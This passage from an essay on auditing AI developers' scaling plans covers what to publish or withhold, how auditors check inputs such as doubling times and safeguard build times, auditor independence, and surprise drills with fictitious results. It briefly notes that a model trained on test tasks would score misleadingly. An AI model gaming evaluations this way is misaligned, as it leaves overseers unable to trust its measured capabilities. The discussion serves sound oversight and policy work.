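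A formula makes this somewhat harder, because nobody can argue that 88 days is more than 180. But the developer supplies the 180-day figure. If it wrote 80 instead, the plan would pass in the fast scenario and the published arithmetic would look fine.

### What to withhold, and who could check

Outsiders need most of the disclosure in order to dispute it. The developer should publish its stories, the four numbers for each capability, the break-evens, the triggers and the name of whoever has the authority to stop training. A few things could go to a regulator alone:

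- the test tasks, since a model trained on them would get a misleading score;
- the dates on which a dangerous model would exist without its safeguards, which would tell a thief when to strike;
- the details of how the company protects its weights;
- any new training method of the kind in the sudden story.

Companies already remove sensitive material from their safety documents. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised to publish redacted versions of key materials, and the current version has separate sections on redactions and on outside reviewers' access. But the company has an interest in what it removes. Chan and Huamani report that METR had what it called "unprecedented access to internal data", yet Anthropic's redactions limited how far METR could publish more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A plan like the invented one depends entirely on that figure.

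An auditor could avoid this problem by publishing only whether the measured doubling time is above or below the plan's break-even. That would tell readers whether the plan still held while revealing little about the company's methods. If the company withheld anything else, the auditor could state what kind of information it was and whether it would change the result.

The inputs are fairly easy to check. An auditor can get E from the dates of past tests and compare S with how long the company took to build earlier safeguards. It can estimate d from internal results and check b by trying to get better performance from the model than the company's own testers did.

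Choosing the auditor is more contentious. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it reviews, though they give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic invited METR, but a company with worse figures could choose not to invite anyone. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers consider requiring evaluation by accredited private auditors or government bodies, or embedding these evaluators in certain companies. They compare this with the American agencies that supervise nuclear plants and national banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, but thezvi says evaluators have so far had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

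Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers for government auditors could let a government slow every company except one it favours. If auditors had to apply the same formula to all developers and publish each result, favouritism would at least be easier to see.

An auditor can't check the stories in the same way but can test the behaviour they describe. The auditor could give the company a fictitious result of 40 hours, without notice, and see who finds out, whether anyone stops the model, and how long engineers take to start work on the safeguards. If they took 20 days to start, S would be 200 days instead of 180, and the break-even would rise from 135 days to 145.
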